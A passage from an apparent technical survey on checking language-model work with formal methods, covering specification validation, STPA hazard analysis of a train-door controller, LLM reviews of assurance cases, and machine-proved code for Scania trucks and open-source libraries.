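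The protocol had flagged the phrase as ambiguous only in the requirement about the cap. The requirement about whether the card must accept the load depends on the same phrase but had no flag, so the protocol certified it for all three programs. These cases count as violations only because Shashank took the request literally, and many shops would want the load rejected. Even so, the protocol should have requested clarification.

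Shashank then added another reader, instructed to adopt the interpretation that nobody had chosen. This removed the three false certificates. Over the ten tasks, the extra readings cost $25 and caused 12 of 87 correct certificates to be withheld. Later changes to the rule reduced that number to three. Because the fix came after the failure, it still needs a test on new tasks.

An automated run on the gift-card request certified seven requirements and asked 24 questions, but nobody measured how long people take to answer the protocol's questions. In another trial, the protocol reviewed 53 short programming requests that researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, and it asked a question backed by a solver on 34 of them. The same model without any tools, told only to ask before coding, asked a question on 56 of 60. For short requests, then, the solver adds a concrete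 example to a question but doesn't find more problems.

### Contrasting formal languages

Shared mistakes are the main weakness of comparing readings. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, try to make them rarer by having the model write in two different formal languages:

1. The model drafts ten specifications of a task.
2. A program cuts the drafts into fragments and builds two small languages from them. Both can express every draft, but they divide it up differently. One might have a single building block for "if p, then ...", while the other has one block for "if ... then" and another for p.
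3. The model writes ten specifications in each language.
4. A solver accepts a specification only if it is equivalent to one in the other language.

One task asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, counting from zero, the answer is 1. A small model wrote 30 specifications directly. The most common version appeared eight times and was wrong, because it accepted −1 for every list as well as the correct answer. Only five specifications were right, so a vote would have chosen the wrong version. The specifications accepted using the two languages were right.

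Dai and colleagues tested three settings of two small models on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, and LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. A specification counted as right if it accepted every reference answer and rejected every buggy program. The table averages the three settings:

| Method | HumanEval+ tasks with an accepted specification | Share right | LiveCodeBench tasks with an accepted specification | Share right |
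|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting languages | 30% | 51% | 9% | 47% |
| Round trip, no repair | 65% | 37% | 52% | 18% |
| Largest group of equivalent drafts | 73% | 33% | 49% | 20% |

Contrasting languages gave the highest share of correct specifications among those accepted, but about half were still wrong. Part of this lead may come from accepting fewer of the hard tasks, since Dai and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal coverage. In their direct test, using two languages reduced shared errors modestly. On HumanEval+, when two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time if they were in the same language and 22% if they were in different languages. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 10% and 6%.

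The method uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as the round trip. Its larger drawback is probably that it leaves 70% to 91% of tasks for someone else to specify.

### Changing the program to test its specification

Mutation testing starts from a program that satisfies its specification. A tool makes one small change to the program, such as deleting a line or replacing < with ≤, and runs the verifier again. If the proof fails, the specification has detected the change. If the proof still succeeds, either the change doesn't affect what the program does or the specification is too weak to detect it.

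The method would expose the wrong door formula. Deleting one rule turns version C back into version B, which still satisfies that formula, so checking the formula does not detect the deletion. An engineer who investigates why will find the race between the train and the door.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) describes a similar weakness in the specification of a program that returns the elements two arrays have in common. The specification requires every element in the result to be in both arrays, but doesn't require every shared element to be in the result. Deleting the step that adds elements leaves a program that always returns an empty list, and Dafny still verifies it.

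Amaral and colleagues' tool made 118,458 changes to 794 Dafny programs, and on average a program's specification caught 82% of the changes to that program. One person then spent eight hours reviewing 284 uncaught changes from 24 files. Of these, 77 pointed to five weak specifications, 157 had no effect on the program's behaviour, and 50 remained unclear. The review took about an hour and a half for each weak specification found. At the same pace, reviewing all 11,035 uncaught changes in methods with postconditions would take about 310 hours. Amaral and colleagues suggest checking each new component during development instead.

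A surviving change doesn't always show what to repair in the specification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a Java method that swaps upper and lower case and returns other characters unchanged. Its specification verifies, but the postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, without specifying which one. The precondition also excludes valid inputs such as "+". If a change to how the method treats "+" survives, someone has to weaken the precondition as well as strengthen the postcondition.

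Another variant changes a test's expected output and checks that the specification rejects it. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) points out that this can raise false alarms when a task has several right answers, because the changed output may be one of them.

### Which faults each method can find

The methods find different faults, so a project could reasonably combine them. In this table, "independent readings" also covers contrasting languages, but only the Formal Context Protocol searches for conflicts.

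| Fault | Back-translation | Round trip | Independent readings | Mutation testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formula leaves out a condition | Usually found | Missed if the later translations are accurate | Found unless both readers leave it out | Found if the program meets the condition and a change breaks it |
| The formula has a wrong number | Usually found | Missed if the later translations are accurate | Found unless both readers make the same mistake | Missed if the program has the same wrong number |
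| The author meant the other reading of an ambiguous sentence | Often missed, because the English fits the sentence | Missed if the later translations are accurate | Found if the readers choose differently | Found only if a reviewer recognises unwanted behaviour |
| Two requirements conflict | Missed | Missed | Found by the search for conflicts | Missed |
| The requirement covers only part of the hazard | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless a reviewer notices |

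A program can show a person these problems, but some of them need a decision. The shop has to decide whether free shipping matters more than a bill that never falls. In one of Dai and colleagues' tasks, a program must say whether a word or any of its rotations occurs in a second word, and the description doesn't mention an empty second word. For that case, eight of the ten specifications in one of the contrasting languages gave "no", while all ten in the other gave "yes". More samples would not show which answer is right, because the task's author never chose one.

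The last row of the table, which would include the bag strap caught in closed doors, needs someone who knows the machine.

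## Studies of hazard analyses and safety arguments

When a requirement covers only part of a hazard, it is usually because nobody thought of the rest. Engineers use a hazard analysis to work out what could go wrong, then argue in an assurance case that they have dealt with what they found. Both documents are mostly prose, but parts of each have a logical structure that a program can check.

### The four steps of STPA

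Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, outline the four steps of STPA:

1. **Define the purpose.** The team lists losses, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. **Model the control structure.** The team draws which controllers command which parts of the system, and what feedback they receive.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, the team asks whether a hazard could follow if a controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
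4. **Identify loss scenarios.** The team works out why a controller might act that way, for instance because a sensor misleads it.

Step 3 is the easiest to formalise, because the analyst asks the same questions about every command. The diagram from step 2 is a graph, so a program can search it for controllers that receive no feedback. In step 1, a program can check that every hazard leads to a listed loss, but not that the list is complete. Step 4 can be partly formalised, because a model checker can produce some scenarios from a model of the controller. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed structure for scenarios so that reviewers can find gaps.

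### A train door in 324 contexts

Thomas, in *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, gives step 3 a mathematical form. An unsafe control action has four parts: the controller, the command, whether the controller provides it or not, and the context. The context is a combination of values that the controller keeps track of. Thomas's door controller has five variables:

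- **Train motion:** stopped, moving or unknown
- **Emergency:** none, evacuation required or unknown
- **Train position:** aligned with the platform, not aligned or unknown
- **Doorway:** person in it, nobody in it or unknown
- **Door position:** fully open, fully closed, partially open or unknown

That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 324 contexts. For each one, engineers have to decide whether opening the door is hazardous and whether not opening it is. They don't need 324 rows, because some variables often make no difference. Thomas's table for the open command has five rows, none of which depends on the doorway or the door's position:

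| Train motion | Emergency | Train position | Is opening hazardous? | Contexts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | None | Any | Yes | 36 |
| Moving | Evacuation | Any | Yes | 36 |
| Stopped | Evacuation | Any | No | 36 |
| Stopped | None | Not at platform | Yes | 12 |
| Stopped | None | At platform | No | 12 |

His table for not opening the door has two hazardous cases, both with the train stopped. In one, passengers need to evacuate. In the other, the door is closing on someone. A final row marks all other contexts as not hazardous.

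An engineer can write each row as a logical condition and use a solver to check whether there is a context to which no row applies, and whether there is a context in which both opening and not opening are hazardous. If a check returns "unsatisfiable", no such context exists. A simple loop would work just as well for 324 contexts, but a solver can also handle exact speeds or dozens of doors.

Checking the first question shows that the five rows for opening cover only 132 of the 324 contexts. Each of the other 192 has an "unknown" in a variable that matters. The tables come from slides that introduce the method, so a real project would presumably add the missing rows. As rows were added, the solver would keep returning uncovered contexts until none were left.

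The table for not opening the doors covers all 324 contexts only because of its last row. That row also implies that a stopped train can safely keep its doors shut when the controller doesn't know whether there is an emergency. A solver can confirm that the table gives a verdict for every context, but it can't confirm that anyone considered each one.

Thomas's example of a conflict is an evacuation while the train is moving, which accounts for 36 contexts. Opening the door could throw people onto the track, and keeping it shut could trap them in a fire. He resolves the conflict by moving the passengers to other cars, stopping the train and then opening the doors. But the table for not opening the door contradicts this example because its final row marks evacuating a moving train as not hazardous. A solver that used that table would miss the conflict.

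It would find another conflict, which the slides don't discuss. Suppose the train is stopped away from a platform, there is no emergency, and the door is closing on someone. Opening the door is hazardous according to one table, and not opening it is hazardous according to the other. Under the requirement that Thomas derives from the analysis, the controller must open the door. That is probably the right choice, but a reviewer should know that the first table lists it as hazardous.

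Filling in unknown values can also create conflicts. A cautious engineer might treat every "unknown" as the worst possible value. For motion, that value is "moving", but for the emergency variable it depends on the command. If a train has stopped between stations, opening the doors is hazardous unless there is an emergency, in which case keeping them shut is hazardous. If the emergency status is unknown, both commands count as hazardous, and someone has to choose between them.

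Thomas also applies the same method outside railways, for example to a valve that isolates a steam generator in a nuclear power plant. Three pipes or tubes may each be ruptured or intact, and the other cooling systems may be adequate or inadequate, which gives 16 contexts. In seven of them, at least one of the pipes or tubes has ruptured and the other cooling is inadequate. Leaving the valve open may then contaminate a second circuit, but closing it cuts off the only working cooling. Thomas suggests it may be best to leave the valve open until the operators find a solution.

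### Hazards and variables that nobody listed

In a 2012 report for Sandia National Laboratories, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas criticises fault trees because engineers cannot check that they have found all the causes. His context tables allow such a check, but only for the variables and hazards that someone has listed.

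Writing the rules in logic sometimes reveals a missing variable. One door rule refers to a door closing on someone, but the five variables record only the door's position, not whether it is opening or closing. The engineer can't write that rule as a formula without adding a sixth variable.

The solver gives no such warning about a variable that is missing from the rules. Thomas's table marks opening the doors of a stopped train during an evacuation as not hazardous, but on a line with two tracks, passengers might step down in front of another train. The model has no variable for the other track, so the solver cannot distinguish a clear track from an occupied one. Adding the variable with three values would raise the number of contexts to 972. The coverage check would still pass, because the old row applies whatever is happening on the other track, so the engineers would have to reconsider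 the row themselves.

A missing hazard is just as invisible. Thomas lists three train door hazards: doors that close on a person, doors that open in motion or away from a platform, and people who can't get out in an emergency. A train dragging someone by a bag strap trapped in its closed doors is not on the list, so nobody considers it when filling in the tables. A language model might help find missing hazards, since its training text describes far more accidents than any one team has read about.

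### How well language models analyse hazards

The early experiments used models that are now obsolete. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of a water heater, such as whether opening a valve too early could make the water dangerously hot. They found something useful in 64% of the answers, the figure Siddique cites, and something incorrect in 59%. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to about 36% for the most complex. In one answer, ChatGPT wrongly said that the valve letting water into the tank does not affect the temperature of the water flowing out.

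Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT's analyses of an automatic emergency brake and an electricity management system with published expert analyses. When they asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT missed some of the unsafe control actions that the experts had found. When they went through STPA step by step, ChatGPT found all of these and others. In the most thorough version, experts reviewed each answer before asking the next question, so the result reflects their work as well as ChatGPT's. The published analysis was also fairly easy to match, since it listed only four unsafe control actions for the brake command.

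Their test of different prompts found a trade-off between the share of answers that were correct and the number of correct answers, which may matter for newer models too. A prompt structured like an unsafe control action raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points over a plain question. But it produced 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions per command than a general prompt that told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert. The general prompt could be the better choice, because reviewers can delete a wrong suggestion in seconds but may never think of a missing one.

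*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a study from Toronto, reports much higher scores. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o the *STPA Handbook*'s losses, hazards and control diagram for an aircraft's wheel brakes. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the model's 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of its 50 loss scenarios correct and useful.

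The score for loss scenarios is too high. The prompt's hazard list included some from the handbook's other examples, such as a satellite that can't collect data and a nuclear plant that leaks. GPT-4o linked 22 of its 50 scenarios to these hazards, and the reviewers accepted all 22. One is "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which has nothing to do with wheel brakes. The study defines an incorrect scenario as one unrelated to the system or its environment, so these 22 should arguably have failed, which would leave 27 good scenarios out of 50.

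The unsafe control actions were about brakes, probably because each had to name a command from the diagram. Even so, one of the five published examples links a failure to engage the automatic wheel brakes to aircraft flying too close together. GPT-4o was better at the narrower task of deciding which losses could follow from which hazards. It found every link in five of the handbook's examples, and at least one of its apparent false alarms was a link the handbook had left out.

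Generating a large number of hazards is no longer difficult. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o analyse an app that recommends hiking trails, and it listed 1,159 hazards for under two dollars. They merged these into 50 with the model's help, while a person decided how finely to divide them. Someone still has to judge whether those 50 hazards matter and whether any are missing.

### Constitutional Meta-STPA

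*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that stops the language model from skipping questions. The model first proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. Ordinary code then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why that type does not apply. Each unsafe control action then gets a slot for a safety constraint.

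Thomas's door controller has four commands (open, stop opening, close and stop closing), so the tool would create 16 slots, four for each command. One slot is for the question of when providing the open command is hazardous. A model could answer "when the train is moving", and the tool would count the slot as complete, although Thomas's method divides the same question into 324 contexts.

Eight validators then check the finished text. They look for:

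- vague language, such as "adequate" or "timely"
- passive voice, which can hide who is responsible
- overconfident claims, such as "certification-ready"
- standards that are not on a reference list
- missing confidence levels
- missing statements of limitations
- leaks of sensitive data
- missing links between items

If a validator finds an error, the tool won't produce a PDF or send an email until someone fixes the error or records a reason for overriding it.

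These are structural checks, not proofs. For example, the constraint "The door controller shall open all doors within two seconds whenever the train is moving" is specific, measurable and in the active voice, and it names the controller responsible. With a confidence level and a link to a hazard, it could pass all eight validators, but a solver given Thomas's table would reject it.

In the main experiment, Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a standard or skipping a type of unsafe control action. They scored the answers from 0 to 2. A prompt with 21 principles for hazard analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The scoring rubric reflects the researchers' view of good behaviour, and the 21 principles spell out much of that view, so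 some improvement was to be expected.

The tool also analysed an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system with models from five companies. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. The slots cover only the controllers and commands that a model has listed, so most of this gap probably comes from differences between the models' control structures. In one run, eight of DeepSeek's answers were cut off, and the tool recorded those slots as "not applicable". This is visible in the log, but a reader who only counts filled slots would think the analysis was complete.

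Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse its own design. Two Claude models together raised all eight principles that govern the tool, such as keeping a log of every call to a model, while two older OpenAI models raised three. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the model's ability is the limiting factor. But the scores came from a keyword search, and a longer description of the same tool increased the OpenAI models' score from three to eight.

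No safety engineers scored the analyses independently, and Tetteh and colleagues call such scoring the most important validation still to be done. Their experiments show that the tool produces more orderly documents, but they do not show that it finds more of the important hazards.

### Model checking the controller

A model checker can test whether a controller ever performs the unsafe control actions that an STPA identified. *Formal Verification of STPA with Model Checking* applies this method to two systems with published hazard analyses. One is an interlock that cuts off high-voltage power when someone opens a door. The other is a car's auto-hold, which keeps the brakes on after the driver releases the pedal. The researchers rewrote each unsafe control action as a formula, modelled the controller and used counterexamples to correct the model.

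They expressed 12 of the 16 auto-hold constraints in NuSMV and 13 in UPPAAL, whose clocks let it handle time limits. Two of the other three concerned abnormal situations outside the model, and one needed a brake specification they couldn't obtain. Nearly all the formulas held in the final models, but several of the published formulas don't match the constraints.

The interlock must not wait too long to turn off the power after the door opens. The UPPAAL formula for this constraint is:

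```
A[] !(x<3 && x>5 && door_pos>=1)
```

`A[]` means "in every reachable state", and `x` is a clock. `x` cannot be both below 3 and above 5, so the formula is vacuously true of every model, including one that never turns off the power.

Another constraint forbids turning on the power while the door is open. The NuSMV formula has "is not" where it should have "is", so it requires a power-on command whenever the door is open. This may be a typing error in the paper. Three of the NuSMV formulas for auto-hold also lack the "always" operator, so NuSMV checks them only in the starting state.

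People wrote all of these formulas without a language model, so the mistakes are not evidence against using one. But they suggest that expert-written formulas are unreliable as reference answers unless someone has checked them too. An automatic search for vacuous properties would have flagged the clock formula in seconds.

### Which steps of a safety argument can be deductive

An assurance case combines results like these into an argument. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common way to draw one, Goal Structuring Notation, which shows claims as rectangles, the reasoning that connects them as parallelograms and the evidence as circles. The case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

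A small argument for the train door has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whenever the controller reads "moving", it commands the doors to stay closed.
2. Whenever the train is moving, the controller reads "moving".
3. Whenever the controller commands the doors to stay closed, they are closed.
4. So whenever the train is moving, the doors are closed.

A proof assistant can confirm in one line that the conclusion follows. If someone deletes premise 3, the proof fails and leaves a goal about the doors unproved. A reader could easily miss the same gap in a 500-page document.

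The premises need different kinds of support. A formal proof about the software can establish premise 1, provided the model matches the code. Premises 2 and 3 are about wheels, sensors and motors, so they rest on tests, maintenance records and engineering judgement. If a wheel locks on a slippery rail, premise 2 is false, but the kernel will still accept the argument.

Deduction does let engineers put an upper limit on the probability that a conclusion is false. If the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false, so the limit is the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false, even if the premises depend on one another. Suppose the engineers put these probabilities at 1 in 10,000 for premise 1 and 1 in 1,000 for each of the other two. The limit is then 21 in 10,000. A perfect proof of premise 1 would reduce it only to 20 in 10,000, so the engineers would do better to spend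 their time on the sensors. The calculation doesn't work for an argument that is persuasive but not deductive, because its conclusion can be false even when every premise is true.

The computer scientist John Rushby has long argued for this division of labour. Yu and colleagues describe a review process that he and others proposed in 2015, which combines logic with epistemic methods, or ways of judging what the evidence justifies. Reviewers use logic to check the steps between claims, which Rushby wants to be deductive wherever possible, and judgement to assess the steps from evidence to the lowest claims. If a step between claims is only plausible, the engineers should find and state the missing premise so that reviewers can challenge it.

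In *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2021), Foster and colleagues present a tool for writing assurance cases in the proof assistant Isabelle. An engineer writes the argument next to the theorems that support it, and Isabelle checks that the argument is well formed and that the theorems it cites exist. Their main example is Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure room. They accept that nobody can fully formalise an assurance case, because people have to validate the models informally.

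Language models could reduce the work of translating existing assurance cases into logic. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) mentions a 2024 proposal in which a language model extracts properties from the text of an assurance case. A program written in Prolog, a logic programming language, then checks the reasoning. It can find contradictions between the extracted properties, but it can't check whether the model extracted them correctly.

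Engineers may also benefit from writing the argument themselves, and they would lose that benefit if a language model wrote it. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (Bloomfield, 2025), a talk prepared with Rushby, raises the possibility that people produce good cases because they struggle with them. An engineer who has spent a week failing to justify premise 2 probably understands the speed sensor better than one who has approved a fluent paragraph about it.

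### Language models as reviewers of safety arguments

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models can review assurance cases. Four models reviewed four cases, including one for a pump that delivers painkillers and one for part of a self-driving car. Each model reviewed each case against four criteria, with three prompt styles and five repetitions, for a total of 960 reviews.

Some reviews were useful. DeepSeek-R1 found that the pump's case claims the designers have dealt with the risk of overdose but offers no evidence or further argument, and it suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Other reviews referred to parts of the argument that don't exist. Models also failed to list all the duplicate labels in a case, even when prompted to. A few lines of ordinary code would find every duplicate, so there is little reason to use a language model for this.

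The models' quality ratings for the cases hardly agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement, because the measure treats ratings of 2 and 3 as being as far apart as ratings of 1 and 5, and the average ratings were all fairly similar. Still, if a project accepted or rejected a case based on one model's rating, the decision would depend heavily on which model it used.

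No agreed set of correct reviews exists for these cases, so one researcher rated the usefulness of all 960 reviews. The ratings can show whether a review is clear and sensible, but not how many faults it missed. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably invent fewer details.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence to support the growing enthusiasm for such uses. They concluded that much remained to be shown before language models could be considered fit for either task.

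### The experiment that is missing

The most informative study would have a language model write a hazard analysis, check it formally and compare the result with an independent analysis by experts. No published study appears to do all three:

| Study | Written by a language model | Formal check | Comparison with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber | Answers about unsafe control actions | None | Two experts graded the answers |
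| Qi and colleagues | Unsafe control actions | None | Published expert analyses |
| Raeisdanaei and colleagues | Unsafe control actions and loss scenarios | None | People graded the output; handbook used for links only |
| Tetteh and colleagues | Whole analysis | None, only structural checks | None |
| *Formal Verification of STPA with Model Checking* | Nothing | NuSMV and UPPAAL | Constraints taken from published analyses |
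| Yu and colleagues | Reviews of assurance cases | None | One researcher rated the reviews |

Tools for working engineers also lack formal checks. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes one such tool, an assistant that has an engineer review the system description and the list of hazards before it estimates the risks.

The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Experts could analyse an unpublished system, so that no model has seen the answers. A language model would then propose the hazards, the variables and a verdict for every context, and a solver would find the gaps and conflicts for the model to repair. Researchers would count missing hazards and wrong verdicts separately, before and after the repairs. The repairs would probably remove most of the gaps and conflicts, but the number of missing hazards might hardly change.

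## Verified code: vehicle controllers, kernels and open-source libraries

Proof checkers work better on program code than on hazard lists, because a program already has an exact meaning and only the requirement needs translating. Language models can write new code to fit a contract, as researchers have tried at the truck manufacturer Scania, or write proofs about software already in use, as Anthropic has done on a large scale.

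### Truck code written to a contract

*Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* (Patil, Ung and Nyberg, 2024) describes a method called spec2code. Engineers write the requirements for a software module both in prose and as Frama-C contracts. A language model then writes the module in C, and a compiler and Frama-C accept or reject it. After a rejection, the error messages go into the next prompt, as in the repair loop for the train door. The messages can also serve as training data.

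The trial left out the repairs and the training, so it measured only first attempts. It used three modules from Scania's repository. One warns of a low fluid level in the steering system, one activates the brake lights, and one starts a backup when the power steering fails. In the truck, a scheduler calls each module every 10 milliseconds, and the module reads its inputs, calculates and writes its outputs. The modules have no loops, so they are much easier to verify than most C programs because nobody has to find loop invariants. Scania's code is private, so the models can't have seen it in training.

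Each module had requirements in three forms. For the brake lights, the high-level prose requires the lights to come on whenever there is a brake light request. A low-level requirement adds detail about the truck's operating state and supply voltage. An engineer turned that into a contract clause, shown here with shorter names:

```
(state == NORMAL || state == EMERGENCY_LIMITED) && voltage != LOW
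    ==> brakeLightEnabled == TRUE
```

The arrow means "implies", so the clause requires nothing when the voltage is low. A program that left the lights off at low voltage would satisfy the clause but break the high-level requirement, which has no exception for low voltage. A program that always enabled the lights would also satisfy the clause. The module has 17 such clauses, and others may cover these cases, but Frama-C checks the program only against the clauses, not against the high-level requirement.

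GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo each wrote every module seven times, once for each combination of the three forms. That produced 42 programs:

| Module | Lines in Scania's version | GPT-4-turbo: compiled | GPT-4-turbo: fully proved | GPT-3.5: compiled | GPT-3.5: fully proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering fluid warning | 200 | 7 of 7 | 1 | 3 of 7 | 0 |
| Brake lights | 400 | 7 of 7 | 1 | 5 of 7 | 0 |
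| Power steering backup | 150 | 7 of 7 | 5 | 6 of 7 | 5 |

Frama-C fully proved 12 of the 42 programs, ten of them versions of the shortest module. (The paper's conclusion mentions full proofs for only two of the modules, but its results include at least one for each.) To accept a program, Frama-C has to prove a list of formulas called goals, whose number varies by program. For several versions of the brake light module, it proved 39 of 40. The share of goals proved doesn't necessarily show how correct a program is, because the unproved goal could be the one that requires the lights to come on. That goal could also be true but too hard for the solver to prove.

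Showing the contract to the language model made surprisingly little difference. Frama-C fully proved a third of the programs whose prompt included the contract (8 of 24) and a third of those whose prompt had the low-level prose but not the contract (4 of 12). All six programs written from the high-level prose alone failed. With so few programs and only one attempt at each, a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed, but the contract seems to have been more useful for checking the code than for explaining the task.

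Patil and colleagues also compared each program with Scania's handwritten version, using a tool that checks for equivalent behaviour. The tool never showed that the two were equivalent. One reason is that the contracts refer to ghost variables, which exist only for the proof, and the generated programs stored them as real variables. The contracts also leave out some of what Scania's code does, and the language models could only implement what the contracts and prose described. The five fully proved GPT-4-turbo versions of the steering backup fell into three groups that the tool could not show to be equivalent to one another. Some of these may differ only in structure, which can also prevent the tool from showing equivalence. Patil and colleagues think the specification allowed several interpretations.

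A human programmer fills such gaps using knowledge of the truck. Patil and colleagues conclude that a language model needs a complete specification, which they consider rare in industry. They leave open whether completing the specification takes more work than the language model saves.

### Calls that a contract does not forbid

A function's contract restricts its results but may not restrict which other functions it calls. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Frama-C proof can succeed despite an unwanted call, as long as the call doesn't affect anything in the contract. For example, a language model might write a function that checks a temperature and also clears a truck's stored fault codes. If the contract covers only the temperature warning, the proof could still succeed,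 and a mechanic would later find no record of earlier faults.

Amilon and colleagues wrote 17 rules to catch such problems. They based the rules on Scania's requirements and coding standards, and included properties that code from language models had violated in earlier work. Eleven rules cover which functions a module may call, in what order, and how its files declare them. The other six cover data, and one of these forbids reading certain stored variables before the program has given them a value. C sets these variables to zero at the start, so a module could use that zero as if it were a sensor reading.

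Many of the rules need a contract for the whole module. In one example, a module reads a sensor and issues warnings. Its contract names the two functions that other modules may call and the five outside functions that the module may call. The module must set up the sensor before reading it and the warning before writing to it. A new Frama-C plugin checks some of the 17 rules. Its developers expect that a program can always decide whether they are met by this kind of code, which has no recursion and may not use function pointers (variables that hold the address of a function to call).

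Researchers tried the plugin on two modules from Scania trucks. They also used Frama-C to check individual functions against their contracts, and Cppcheck to find breaches of a widely used set of rules for safe C. In preliminary experiments, two language models wrote versions of these modules that passed every check. That is a clear advance on 2024, but people had written the contracts from informal requirements, so the models didn't have to translate the requirements themselves, a step where many errors occur. The plugin also can't find kinds of fault that its rules don't describe, such as a function taking too long to run.

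### From person-years to weeks

Much safety-critical software already exists, and replacing it would bring new risks. A language model can instead write a proof about the existing code. Before language models, such proofs took a great deal of labor. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the seL4 proof at 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. The work took 20 person-years, or one person-year for about 435 lines of C. At that rate, Scania's 400-line brake light module would take about 11 person-months, although a module without loops should be much faster to verify than an operating system kernel.

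Language models first took over individual steps of such proofs. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by an engineer at the formal-methods company Galois, reports that the coding agent Claude Code completed many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to act as "project manager" for the whole job. A system presented in 2026 at OSDI, an operating systems conference, proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4. The remaining theorems are presumably harder than average, so proving them by hand would probably take more than 22.4% of the original effort.

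The campaign that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published in October 2026 covered whole programs and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Even if all 15 authors worked full-time for four weeks, that would be 60 person-weeks, or little more than one person-year. This estimate leaves out the computing cost and any tools the team had built earlier. The comparison with seL4 also needs care, because the seL4 proof shows that the system meets its specification, whereas most of the new proofs show only that a program doesn't crash.

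### Turning a test into a theorem

The 123 libraries in the campaign all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and reports any that make it crash. Each library has one or more entry points, small test programs that pass the fuzzer's input to some of the library's functions.

Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into formal specifications, which saved them from writing a separate specification for each library:

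1. They took the test program and the library as a single compiled program for RISC-V processors.
2. They stated a theorem about the compiled program. For every input under 64 MB, it exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the theorem in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked it.

A memory-safety error occurs when a program accesses memory it shouldn't, for example by writing past the end of a list. An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code to stop the program if the condition is false.

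The theorem covers far more inputs than any amount of fuzzing could. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them. A proof can cover whole classes of inputs at once, as the induction for the train door covers runs of any length.

Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points. It failed on some others, whose specifications Anthropic is also publishing, so the figure of 239 doesn't show how often an attempt succeeds. Claude also fixed bugs it had found in some libraries. For those libraries, the theorem applies to the repaired code and guarantees nothing about the old version, which some people may still run.

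OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines for the same project. Either way, the proofs are too long for a person to read in full. Reading 180 million lines at one line per second without a break would take almost six years. People still have to read the theorem and the model of the processor and operating system, which are much shorter.

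### What an assertion adds

The strength of a no-crash theorem depends on the test program. If the test passes its input to a library and ignores the answer, the theorem doesn't show whether the answer is right. But if the test compresses the input, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, the program can exit normally on every input only if compression never loses data.

Engineers could use the same technique for a safety requirement. In this made-up test for the train-door controller, each byte of the input stands for one combination of sensor readings and button presses:

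```
for each byte b in the input:
    step(b)
    assert(!(moving && door_open))
```

The assertion stops the program if the train is moving with its door open. Versions A and B would fail on a one-byte input if that byte lets the train start and the door open in the same step. For version C, the no-crash theorem would establish the requirement for every sequence of up to 64 million steps, or about a week of operation at one step every 10 milliseconds. Longer runs would need an argument by induction, but any proof about a loop needs a loop invariant, and the same one would probably cover runs of any length.

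All three versions would pass a test without the assertion, since none of them crashes. The assertion is therefore the only line that expresses the theorem's safety requirement. Somebody has to write it, and they can misstate the requirement in all the ways they could in a temporal formula.

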